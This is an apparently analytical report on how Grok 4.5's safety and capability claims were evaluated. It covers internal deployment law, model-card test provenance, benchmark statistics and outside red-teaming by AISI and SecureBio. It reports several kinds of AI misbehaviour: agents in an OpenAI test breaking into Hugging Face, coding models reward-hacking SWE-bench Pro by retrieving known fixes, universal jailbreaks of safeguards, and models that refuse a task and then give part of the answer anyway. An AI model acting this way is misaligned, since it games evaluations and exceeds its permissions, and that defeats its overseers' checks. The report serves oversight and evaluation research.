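Musk presented the plan as good for safety. He called SpaceX's staff "some of the very best humans on Earth" and told them that Grok would inherit their "thoughts and ideas and beliefs" (Fortune, 2026). Training data does influence how a model behaves, but a record of people's engineering work contains little about how to treat a suicidal teenager. And if a model did inherit its testers' beliefs, the testers would find it hard to notice where those beliefs were wrong, because the model's mistakes would seem right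 to them.

Privacy concerns could also affect the evidence, because employees who fear that their private conversations or performance data will be exposed may be less frank in writing, including about Grok. Meta began collecting employee data for AI training in April and paused in June after such data became visible across the company, according to Free Press Journal.

### Harm before release

Using an unreleased model inside a company can cause harm. The break-in at Hugging Face began with agents in an OpenAI test in which Hugging Face had no part. Because of this risk, Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine internal deployment as well as public products.

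*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, made the fullest early case for governing internal deployment. Developers often give their staff a new model well before the public gets it, with more computing power, fewer restrictions and access to sensitive systems. The primer concentrates on two dangers. The first is that a developer uses AI to automate AI research, and progress accelerates out of public view. A model with aims of its own could then pass them on to its successors or gain resources before anyone noticed. The second is that a company, or a few people inside it, could use capabilities that nobody else knows about to acquire power without the usual checks.

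Parts of the first scenario already exist in a modest form. Cursor writes that it used the previous model to speed up development of Grok 4.5, partly by having large groups of agents build and test training environments, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months. SpaceXAI tests its models on 29 tasks drawn from its own AI development, including auditing training data and creating new evaluations. This is also a problem for independence, because if a model helps write its successor's tests, the two may share blind spots even when the engineers are scrupulous.

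The dangers described in the primer seem remote from the Grok 4.5 beta, however. By Musk's own account, the model was weaker than one Anthropic already sold, so using it for ten days at SpaceX and Tesla gave nobody a secret advantage in capability. An internal trial also exposes fewer people than an immediate public release, and the developer can end it quickly. Both points are weaker when a developer's unreleased model is the most capable anywhere, particularly if staff let it run with little supervision.

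Grok 4.5 also carries a more ordinary risk. Its first users outside the AI unit worked for companies that make rockets and cars, so faulty code from the model could in principle have reached a vehicle before the public had access to the model. SpaceXAI advises against using it for autonomous decisions in safety-critical systems without human oversight and expert validation. Ordinary software reviews should catch most mistakes, and there is no report of such harm.

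### What the law requires for internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, covers internal use of AI models. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must review its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

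These duties are limited. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the developer doesn't need anyone's approval before starting an internal trial. The Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and SpaceXAI's model card gives no figure for Grok 4.5. At the recent pace of releases, a developer could start and finish two internal trials between quarterly summaries.

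A trial at an affiliate is also difficult to classify under the Act. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, and it must then publish a transparency report. Sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. Tesla is a separate company, so the beta there might have counted as deployment if its engineers were mainly using the model for their work, but not if they were mainly testing it, and they were presumably doing both.

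The EU AI Act's main duties for developers of general-purpose models begin when a model goes on the EU market. Its recitals, the explanatory notes before the legal text, generally exclude a model used only for internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, also covers the period before release. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models assess risks throughout development, with lighter evaluations at points they define in advance, and protect unreleased models against theft. Before the model goes on the market, they complete a full report for the EU's AI Office, including how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

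xAI signed that chapter in 2025 but not those on transparency and copyright. Grok 4.5 was not available in the EU on release day, Axios reported, so the full report was probably not yet due when engineers in the group began using the model.

### What other developers do before internal use

Other leading developers have made more specific commitments about internal use. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to testing agents that it deploys only internally if they substantially advance what its models can do. The framework requires safeguards before public release for capabilities in its "High" category, and during development as well for those in its "Critical" category.

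In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. For these reviews, the developer writes a structured argument, with evidence, that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had reviewed the behaviour of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing widespread internal use. It said it had not held back earlier models for such a review. A day allows time for many automated tests but little careful human investigation. In 2025, Anthropic also let METR review its assessment of whether a model might sabotage work, including work inside the company.

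SpaceXAI has not published a comparable check that Grok 4.5 had to pass before engineers at SpaceX and Tesla received it, though it may have run one privately. A published commitment is not always enough, since OpenAI's framework was more than a year old when its agents broke into Hugging Face. None of these commitments lets an outsider stop a model's internal use.

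## The developer's published results beside outside measurements

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 and published its model card on 14 July. *Model Drop*, a newsletter article from the day after the release, noted that xAI had issued cards for Grok 4 and 4.1 but not yet for 4.5. Customers could compare the model's coding scores with its rivals' from the first day, but they waited six days for a card with the developer's safety results. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken California law by releasing the model without a transparency report. Outsiders can't easily determine whether it did without knowing how much computation SpaceXAI used to train the model.

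### Who wrote, ran and graded the tests

SpaceXAI revised the card on 20 July. The revised version has 35 tests, and outsiders did much more of the work on some than on others. Each test involves writing the tasks, running the model on them and grading the results, and a developer that controls any of these steps can influence the score.

Eight of the 35 results come from outside testers or their public leaderboards. Artificial Analysis supplied four, the data company Datacurve and the recruitment and data company Mercor ran one each, and SpaceXAI took the other two from public leaderboards. All eight measure capability. SpaceXAI names no outside tester for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) or refusals, although it used one outside question set for requests about radiological and nuclear weapons.

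| Test | Tasks written by | Run by | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.0 (coding) | Datacurve | Artificial Analysis, in each developer's harness | Automatic checks |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Datacurve | Datacurve, in one common harness | Automatic checks |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | Artificial Analysis, in the style of an older test | Artificial Analysis | Comparisons of pairs of answers |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual (coding) | Outside researchers | Cursor | Automatic checks |
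| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | Outside researchers | SpaceXAI, in Grok Build | Automatic checks |
| MASK-Rectified (honesty) | Outside researchers, adapted by SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI's revised rules |
| FalseClaimBench (truthful reporting) | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | Comparison with the finished work |
| General refusals | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | A separate AI model |
| Jailbreaks | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | Not described |

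Some of the comparisons combine results from different testers. For Terminal-Bench, SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.5 in its own tool and took competitors' scores from their developers' documents or from leaderboards. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 84.3%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and Grok 4.5 scored 83.3%. With gaps this small, a different time limit or number of attempts could easily change the order.

A single figure can also hide differences within a test. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 complied with 1.1% of harmful requests in a set translated into six languages. If each language has the same number of requests, the rate could be 1.1% in every language, or it could be 0.5% in five and 4.1% in the sixth. A customer in Riyadh or Tokyo would learn much more from separate figures for each language.

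### Tests that only the developer can run

The revised card lists rivals' scores beside Grok 4.5's on 19 tests that produce a single ranking. Grok came first or tied for first on three of the 17 tests that outsiders wrote, and came first on both tests that SpaceXAI wrote.

Two tests are too few to establish a pattern, and there is an innocent explanation. A team often writes a test because it has noticed a fault, then trains its model until the fault becomes rare. That model will do well on the test, while rivals whose developers worked on other faults will not. The improvement may be real, but the ranking would still partly reflect which faults SpaceXAI chose to measure.

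FalseClaimBench compares what a coding agent reports having done with the state of the files, which is a sensible way to catch an agent that claims to have fixed something it never touched. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, against 59% for Opus 4.8. SpaceXAI has not published the tasks or said how many there are, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test or calculate its margin of error.

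Results on HackerBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, depend more on SpaceXAI's own policy. The test measures how often a model complies with requests it should refuse and how often it refuses harmless ones. Some of the requests it should refuse are "dual-use", meaning that both attackers and defenders might make them. If a rival developer deliberately lets its model help defenders with such requests, the model will look unsafe on this test, even if the policy is reasonable.

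SpaceXAI's in-house test of AI development work has only 29 tasks, so each is worth about 3.4 percentage points. If a model attempts each task once, is graded pass or fail, and succeeds about half the time, the standard error of its score is 9 points. The chart's vertical axis covers 17.5 points, less than two standard errors, so the order of the models could easily be due to chance. Partial credit or repeated attempts would reduce the error, but SpaceXAI doesn't report a margin of error.

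SpaceXAI did help its competitors in one way, by not scoring their models on tasks they refused. GPT-5.6 Sol refused two of the 29 tasks and GPT-5.5 refused one. Counting refusals as failures would have turned a score of 55% on 27 tasks into 51% on 29.

### The regraded honesty test

MASK, the outside honesty test, checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie. SpaceXAI used a version called MASK-Rectified, which does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. On this version, Grok 4.5 was dishonest 0.67% of the time.

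The change is defensible, since an actor reciting a false line isn't lying. But the developer itself decided when role-playing was obvious. The change also means that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A week after xAI published its 50% limit on MASK in 2025, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The company explained that it did not expect people to use that model as a general assistant. Nobody can tell how much of the difference between 71.9% and 0.67% comes from a more honest model and how much from more lenient grading. SpaceXAI could find out by grading the same Grok 4.5 responses under both sets of rules.

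At the launch, Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, Axios reported. The card gives no competitor's score on any of its three behaviour tests, which are MASK-Rectified, a test of sycophancy (giving up a correct answer to agree with the user) and a test of bias in contentious questions. Grok 4.5 showed bias in 20.4% of cases on the bias test, by far the worst of its three results. The behaviour chapter of SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6 includes the other two tests but not the bias test.

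### What SpaceXAI changed in six days

In the first version of SpaceXAI's card, Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% on CyberGym, a test of finding and exploiting known software flaws, while Opus 4.8 scored zero, with a note that Anthropic's models had refused to do the tasks. SpaceXAI had tested Grok without its usual safeguards, so the chart compared Grok's ability with Opus's refusals. The revised card uses Anthropic's own figure of 78.1% for Opus 4.8 and adds two models that scored higher than Grok, which moves Grok from first place to third.

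Most of the other clear changes in ranking also went against Grok. When SpaceXAI added GPT-5.6 Sol to a test of banking tasks, Grok lost first place by 0.4 points. In one change that favored Grok, SpaceXAI removed GPT-5.5 from FalseClaimBench, where it had been second with 65%, and Grok's lead over the next model listed grew from 19 points to 25.

The revision also seems to have introduced an error. In the first version, Grok scored 85.3% on a web research test and Opus 4.8 scored 84.8%. The revised figures are 38.4% and 40.7%, the same as the two models' scores on an unrelated database test a page earlier. Someone probably copied the wrong numbers, which put Grok behind Opus 4.8 instead of ahead.

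A less visible change concerns dangerous biology and chemistry. The first version described the scores on one set of multiple-choice questions as measured with safeguards on. The revised version describes all the chapter's tests as run without safeguards unless stated otherwise, but reports the same scores for those questions, 90.9% and 87.3%. The safeguards may have made no difference to those scores, or one description may have been wrong. Because safeguards can hide a model's knowledge, the discrepancy matters for SpaceXAI's judgement that this knowledge is below its threshold.

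These mistakes look more like hurried work than a deliberate effort to make Grok look good. The revised card has a new date but no list of changes, so a reader who copied a figure on 15 July would have had no easy way to learn that it was out of date.

### DeepSWE with two harnesses

SpaceXAI published Grok 4.5's results on two versions of DeepSWE, a test in which a model fixes problems in real code repositories. Artificial Analysis ran version 1.0 with each developer's own harness, while Datacurve ran version 1.1 with the same harness, mini-swe-agent, for every model.

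| Model | DeepSWE 1.0, own harness | DeepSWE 1.1, common harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 66.1% | 70.0% | +3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 67.0% | +2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | 59.0% | +3.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 62.0% | 53.0% | −9.0 |

Grok went from six points ahead of Opus 4.8 to six points behind. Harness fit would explain this well if SpaceXAI trained Grok to work with its own tools. But Datacurve also revised the test, and perhaps the revision removed tasks that Grok had solved or made the checks stricter in ways that affected it more. Each change in the table is the sum of two effects:

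change = effect of the new version + effect of the new harness

One equation can't determine two unknowns. Running version 1.0 in the common harness, or version 1.1 in each developer's own, would separate them.

Chance probably played some part too. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, according to AgentRanks' *AI Coding News*. With one attempt per task, each of Grok's two scores has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 6.5 points if the errors are unrelated. A nine-point fall would then be unremarkable. However, much of that error should cancel out because the two versions presumably share many tasks. All three rivals' scores also rose, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

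The choice of DeepSWE version affects Grok's overall standing as a coding agent. Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index combines DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and a test of questions about code. In *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026), Artificial Analysis reported an index score of 76 for Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, level with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. A simple average of the card's figures for the three tests gives almost the same result, 76.4 for Grok and 76.2 for GPT-5.5. If the scores from DeepSWE 1.1 replace those from 1.0, Grok's average falls to 73.4 and GPT-5.5's rises to 77.1.

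As with Composer, which figure is more useful depends on the harness the customer will use. SpaceXAI deserves credit for publishing both DeepSWE results, since it could have left out the worse one.

### Two hallucination rates for one model

A language model hallucinates when it states something false or unsupported as fact. SpaceXAI reports a hallucination rate of 0.98% for Grok 4.5, while Artificial Analysis reports 54%. The two figures are percentages of different things, so they don't contradict each other.

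SpaceXAI asked the model for information and used a separate grader to flag claims that the evidence did not support. Artificial Analysis asked factual questions, then looked only at those the model did not answer correctly. Its rate is the share of these on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. If *a* is the share of correct answers and *h* the hallucination rate, the share of all questions with a wrong answer is

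w = (1 − a)h

Grok 4.5 answered 52% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 54% of the remaining 48%, or about 26% of all the questions. It scored 26 on Artificial Analysis's index for this test, which matches 52% right minus 26% wrong.

| | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 35% | 52% |
| Wrong answers | About 16% | About 26% |
| Neither, mostly "I don't know" | About 49% | About 22% |
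| Hallucination rate | 25% | 54% |

Grok 4.5's hallucination rate was more than double the older model's, but it also answered many more questions correctly. Whether it is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful when 35 − 16.25k = 52 − 25.9k, which gives k ≈ 1.8. Grok 4.5 is more useful below that value, for example to someone writing a pub quiz who can check the answers. Someone who looks up drug doses without checking them would be safer with the older model, though using neither would be safer still.

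SpaceXAI's 0.98% is still far below 26%. The questions were probably easier, or the model had search results to rely on, since the card puts this test in its chapter on search. SpaceXAI has not published the questions or said how many it asked, so its comparison with GPT-5.5, which had a rate of 1.14%, is also hard to interpret. Distinguishing 0.98% from 1.14% at the usual 95% level would take roughly 31,000 questions per model.

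### What outside tests confirmed

Musk described Grok 4.5 as "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", Axios reported. Outside measurements support most of this. Nine days after the release, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported scores of 54 for Grok 4.5 and 56 for Opus 4.8 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. Grok 4.5 scored 16 points higher than its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

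Outside measurements support the cost claims particularly well. Artificial Analysis found that Grok's list price was more than 60% below Opus 4.8's and that it used over 60% fewer output tokens per task. As a coding agent, Grok cost about $2.50 per task, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5. *Model Drop* cites an independent speed measurement of about 90 tokens per second, slightly better than the 80 that SpaceXAI had claimed.

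Grok 4.5's results in outside tests of particular kinds of work were mixed but generally strong. It scored 51.2% on Mercor's tests of realistic software engineering, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 47.3% and behind only Fable 5. On office work, Artificial Analysis rated Grok at 1543 and Opus 4.8 at 1600, on a scale adapted from chess. If the scale works as it does in chess, that gap means graders would prefer Opus's work about 58% of the time.

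These results also count against the suspicion that an integrated company will exaggerate how good its model is. Musk had praised a model that his own companies built and tried out, and a company with no known ownership tie to SpaceX measured something close to what he had claimed. Those measurements cover capability and price. The card has no comparable outside measurements for the safety results.

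### The same model in fourth place and in 37th

Artificial Analysis placed Grok 4.5 fourth on the day of its release. By 17 July, with its score unchanged, it was seventh at best, because OpenAI had released two higher-scoring models and the Chinese company Moonshot had released one, Kimi K3.

Another independent tester, Vals AI, ranks the model far lower. Its *Grok 4.5* (2026) lists the model 37th of 45, with a score of 44.72%. Vals AI tested the model on release day, but the ranking is more recent, and Vals AI has changed its index since the release. According to *Vals Index* (2026), it rebuilt the index on 13 August with new private tests in finance, coding and law. On 25 September it added tax and switched to a much harder coding test, which lowered scores. It revised the index again on 19 October.

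Vals AI's *Grok 4.6* (2026) gives that model 71.82% on the index, apparently in sixth place. That score would have beaten every model on the late November list, including Fable 5.2 with 70.06% and Grok 4.6's successor, Grok 4.7, with 56.53%, so it must come from a much easier version of the index. Grok 4.6 is a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), so Grok 4.5 probably did much better on that version too, though how much better is a guess.

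Newer competitors explain a good part of the rest. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July 2026, the month it was released, and 32nd on the Vals Index in November, when it was already old.

Grok 4.5's age may not explain the whole gap. SpaceXAI and Cursor built the model largely for programmers, but coding makes up only 37% of the Vals Index, while finance makes up 52%. Vals AI also used its own settings, and six of the index's eight tests are private, so developers can't practise on the exact tasks in those six. Some of Grok's weakness on the index could therefore be real. But its rank of "37th of 45" doesn't correct the launch results, because it compares a July model with the models ranked in November.

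### Picking the best of several versions

A developer can publish an accurate score and still mislead if it tested several versions and reported only the best. Suppose it trains *n* versions of a model that are all equally good, and each one's score varies by chance with a standard deviation σ. The expected highest score is

E[max] = μ + m_n σ

where μ is the true average and m_n grows with the number of versions. With normally distributed scores and σ equal to 2 points, the advantage is:

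| Versions tested | m_n | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points |

The last row comes from a real case. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and they argued that the site's rules favoured a few large companies that could test many versions and reveal only the best one. LMArena, which runs the site, replied that it had announced its private testing policy in advance and that other developers could also test privately. It disputed several of the paper's figures and argued that a model's public score is based on new votes collected after release.

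The reply about fresh votes is partly right, as the same mathematics shows. Versions usually differ in quality, and choosing the best one is ordinary product development. Suppose true quality varies with standard deviation τ and luck with standard deviation σ. The winner's expected lead over the average version is m_n√(τ² + σ²), and the share of that lead that reflects real quality is τ²/(τ² + σ²). If both standard deviations are 2 points and there are ten versions, the winner leads by 4.4 points on average, of which 2.2 reflect real quality. Fresh votes would remove the 2.2 points that come from luck, but not the advantage a version gets from giving the kind of answer that voters on one website happen to like.

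Nothing public suggests that SpaceXAI chose Grok 4.5 from many versions by its benchmark scores. But choosing which tests to publish can inflate results in the same way. If a developer runs 50 benchmarks and publishes only the best ten, its model will look better than it is. This is somewhat less of a concern with the card, because it reports many tests and Grok lost most of the comparisons.

### Cursor's audit of rival models

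Integration can also give an interested party the skill and motive to examine its competitors. SWE-bench Pro, a public coding benchmark, uses problems that programmers have already solved, so the solutions are often on the web. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor checked whether models were looking up the solutions. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 without seeing which had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the repository's history.

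Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the test again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points (63%), but the score fell by only 14 points when the model could no longer retrieve them. The model could apparently have solved about three quarters of those problems without retrieving the fixes.

Cursor had reasons to like this result. It sells models that compete with Anthropic's, and by July Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, was calling it SpaceX's "soon-to-be subsidiary". The audit also gave Cursor an argument for private benchmarks such as CursorBench. But Jain reports that OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newest Claude models, and that Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell by 20.7 points, the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro in the study. Cursor's decision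 to include Composer suggests that embarrassing Anthropic was not its only aim.

The method has weaknesses unrelated to motive. Jain does not report how the auditor's judgements compare with those of human reviewers, and the amount of cheating depended on the prompt. Cursor also used copies of the test from before its maintainers removed the later history, so other testers may find fewer cases of cheating that relied on that history.

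A conflict of interest makes a finding weaker evidence but not necessarily false. Suppose a neutral tester would report a problem 90% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. Its report multiplies the odds that the problem is real by nine. If a conflicted tester would also report a real problem 90% of the time, but a nonexistent one 30% of the time, its report multiplies the odds by only three. If a second tester with the same error rates but an unrelated interest also reported the problem, the two reports together would multiply the odds by nine.

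Outside measurements support only part of Cursor's audit. AgentRanks describes an audit by Datacurve which found that two earlier Opus models had read the known fix from the repository's history in more than 12% of runs. Cursor found a similar rate, 9%, for the same shortcut in Opus 4.8. Datacurve has a competing benchmark to promote but no evident reason to help Cursor. Cursor's result for the more common shortcut, looking up the fix online, has no comparable outside replication.

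OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports other serious problems with SWE-bench Pro. It estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, often because the hidden checks require details that the instructions never mention. OpenAI did not examine whether models looked up answers, but its estimate makes very high scores look suspicious. If only 70% of tasks are sound, a model that scores 87.1% must have passed many broken ones. Some of these have checks that are too easy, but a model could also pass a check that requires unstated details by looking up the official solution.

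Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on settings. SpaceXAI's card lists Opus 4.8 at 69.2%, whereas Cursor had measured 87.1% with open access and 73.0% without it. SpaceXAI gives Grok 4.5 a score of 64.7% and says it applied controls against cheating, citing Cursor's audit. It does not say where the rivals' scores came from. If other developers measured them without such controls, the comparison was unfair to Grok.

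### Who reports on social impacts

The Grok 4.5 card is one document from one developer. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It covers seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

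The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report got 0 if it had no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. After adjusting for other differences, the odds of a higher score were 9 to 106 times as high for outsiders as for developers, depending on the subject.

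Part of this gap comes from how the two samples were built. A peer-reviewed paper about bias entered the sample because it evaluated bias, so it could hardly score 0 on that subject, whereas a developer's report scored 0 for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a report contains, not how good the evaluation was. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint work by developers and specialist safety evaluators because it mostly concerned other subjects, such as biological weapons. The study therefore can't show that outsiders test dangerous capabilities better than developers do.

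Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that build models, and their answers give a clearer idea of why developers leave things out. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because they did not want to look bad. Earlier reports included these figures more often, so difficulty measuring them can't be the whole explanation.

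On the same scale, the refusal results in the Grok 4.5 card would probably earn a 2, since they include exact percentages but few details about the prompts. The card doesn't cover energy use, privacy or the people who labelled the training data. Outsiders can fill some such gaps, and they already do most of the detailed work on bias. But they can't find out how much electricity a training run used or what a company paid its data labellers. Only 8% of the developers' reports in the study mentioned data labelling work, and outsiders had published almost nothing about it.

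## How adversarial outside testing works and what it has found

SpaceXAI does not name any outside tester for Grok 4.5's safeguards, but some of its competitors let outsiders attack their models before release, and several of those testers publish their findings. Their reports show that outside testing can add to a developer's own work, but that it often ends without a firm answer.

### From the contract to the published report

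An outside assessment starts with an agreement that sets its scope and may also cover payment and confidentiality. Because the scope is limited, an accurate report can still omit what a reader most wants to know. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents that had broken into Hugging Face, such as how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the intrusion went.

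The outside testers then ask the developer for access. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, requests a version close to the one the public will get and another without safety filters or safety training. If the developer provides too little access for a proper assessment, SecureBio says so in its public report.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. A model may fail a task because it had poor tools or ran out of computing time, so testers vary the instructions and the harness and allow more attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing changes its measured capability. Developers can help with elicitation because they know their models best. For example, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own harness. A harness that suits a particular model distorts comparisons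 between products, but it is useful in tests for dangerous abilities, where the tester wants to know the most the model could do.

Outside testers can use benchmarks, red teaming or both. SecureBio combines benchmarks with open-ended conversations between its biologists and the model. When testers report a successful attack, the developer tries to reproduce it, changes the safeguards and may ask the testers to try again.

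Before publication, SecureBio shows its report to the developer, which can point out confidential business information but may not remove unfavourable findings. To keep its tests usable on later models, SecureBio gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't train a model on the tasks it failed, and it shares some tasks with no one. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the secret ones, a likely cause is that its training data included the shared tasks.

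### What each kind of access reveals

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They are mainly concerned about false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous ability that the model has.

| What the tester gets | False negatives it helps to remove |
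|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model before release | Obvious faults that the developer overlooked |
| A version without safeguards | Dangerous knowledge that refusals or filters hide |
| Reasoning records | Refusals and deliberate underperformance that look like inability |
| Output probabilities and the ability to retrain a copy | Rare answers, and abilities that prompts alone don't draw out |
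| Full access to the model's internal workings | Hidden behaviour that no tested input happens to trigger |
| Company documents and test records | Gaps in the developer's tests, and results measured only with safeguards on |

This scheme classes queries, unprotected versions and reasoning records as "black-box" access because the tester sees only the model's inputs and text outputs. "Grey-box" access adds output probabilities and some retraining, and "white-box" access lets the tester examine the model's internal activity.

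Testers need far fewer samples if they can see a model's output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. If a particular dangerous answer appears once in 10,000 tries, a tester who sees only answers needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester with the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is without sampling it.

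One kind of access can't fully replace another. Charnock and colleagues note that some hidden flaws are very hard to find through queries, even for a tester who has the whole training dataset. Deep access is also of little use without enough time. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not tried white-box testing on any closed model as of January 2026, so the evidence for its benefits comes from models with published weights.

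Developers have a reasonable case for caution about outside testing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, lists seven security risks, including model theft, accidental exposure and stolen login details. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can probably manage such risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, issuing temporary accounts or having testers work on site. Other industries already use several of these measures. The reply is plausible, but neither side has figures for how often testers leak anything.

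### Searching for the worst case

Most benchmarks report an average, while an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − r)^k

Suppose the success rate per attempt, r, is 0.73%, somewhat lower than the 1.1% of translated harmful requests that Grok 4.5 complied with. The chance of at least one success is then about 52% in 100 attempts and 95% in about 410.

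Real attempts are not independent, and this can matter more than the average success rate. If 99 in 100 approaches never work on a model and the remaining one works 73% of the time, the average is still 0.73%. Someone who picks one approach at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of ever succeeding, while someone who picks 100 approaches at random and tries each once has the same 52% chance as before. But once someone finds the approach that works, they and everyone they tell can succeed on 73% of later attempts.

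Skilled attackers also learn from each refusal and reuse their methods on other models. A low average success rate for a fixed set of attacks therefore shows mainly that the model resists attacks its developer already knew about.

A search for the worst case has a different weakness, because the result depends on who searches and for how long. The effort needed to break the safeguards is therefore often more informative than whether anyone broke them.

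### UK tests of OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how far a developer's search and an outsider's can differ. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. With the best jailbreak from this search and blocking switched off, the model could solve 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. The safeguards in place at the time cut that to 10.0%, and improved safeguards cut it to zero.

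AISI then found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours. Some allowed the model to carry out long tasks, and they appeared to leave its abilities intact. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

These results are compatible because the zero was for one attack that OpenAI had already studied and defended against. A reader who saw only that figure would still have thought the safeguards were much stronger than they were. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing AISI's findings in its own card.

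AISI had help that an ordinary attacker would not have. It could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and saw immediately which messages the filters had flagged. Without that help, an attacker would probably need longer than a few hours. But there are many more attackers than AISI staff, and they can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale.

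In December 2025, AISI reported that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, so one more jailbreak is weak evidence of how a model compares with others. AISI's figures on effort are more informative. For some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as one from minutes to several hours between model generations. Safeguards can evidently improve a great deal without becoming unbreakable, and a simple pass or fail result would miss that improvement.

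### Biological tests with and without safeguards

Two assessments by SecureBio show what access to a model without safeguards adds to testing. SecureBio (2026) had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous questions, but the models were still trained to refuse them.

The knowledge tests gave clear results. On a test of practical virology, the newer version scored 52.0%, higher than any human expert who had taken it. The results were much less clear on tests in which the model had to carry out a protein design project, because its safeguards made it refuse so many tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. SecureBio also couldn't judge how often the public product would refuse dangerous requests, because the public product would have filters that were off in the version it tested.

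Even the refusals needed careful reading, because the model sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the solution, occasionally as a suggested "alternative". An automatic count of refusals would have made the model look safer than it was.

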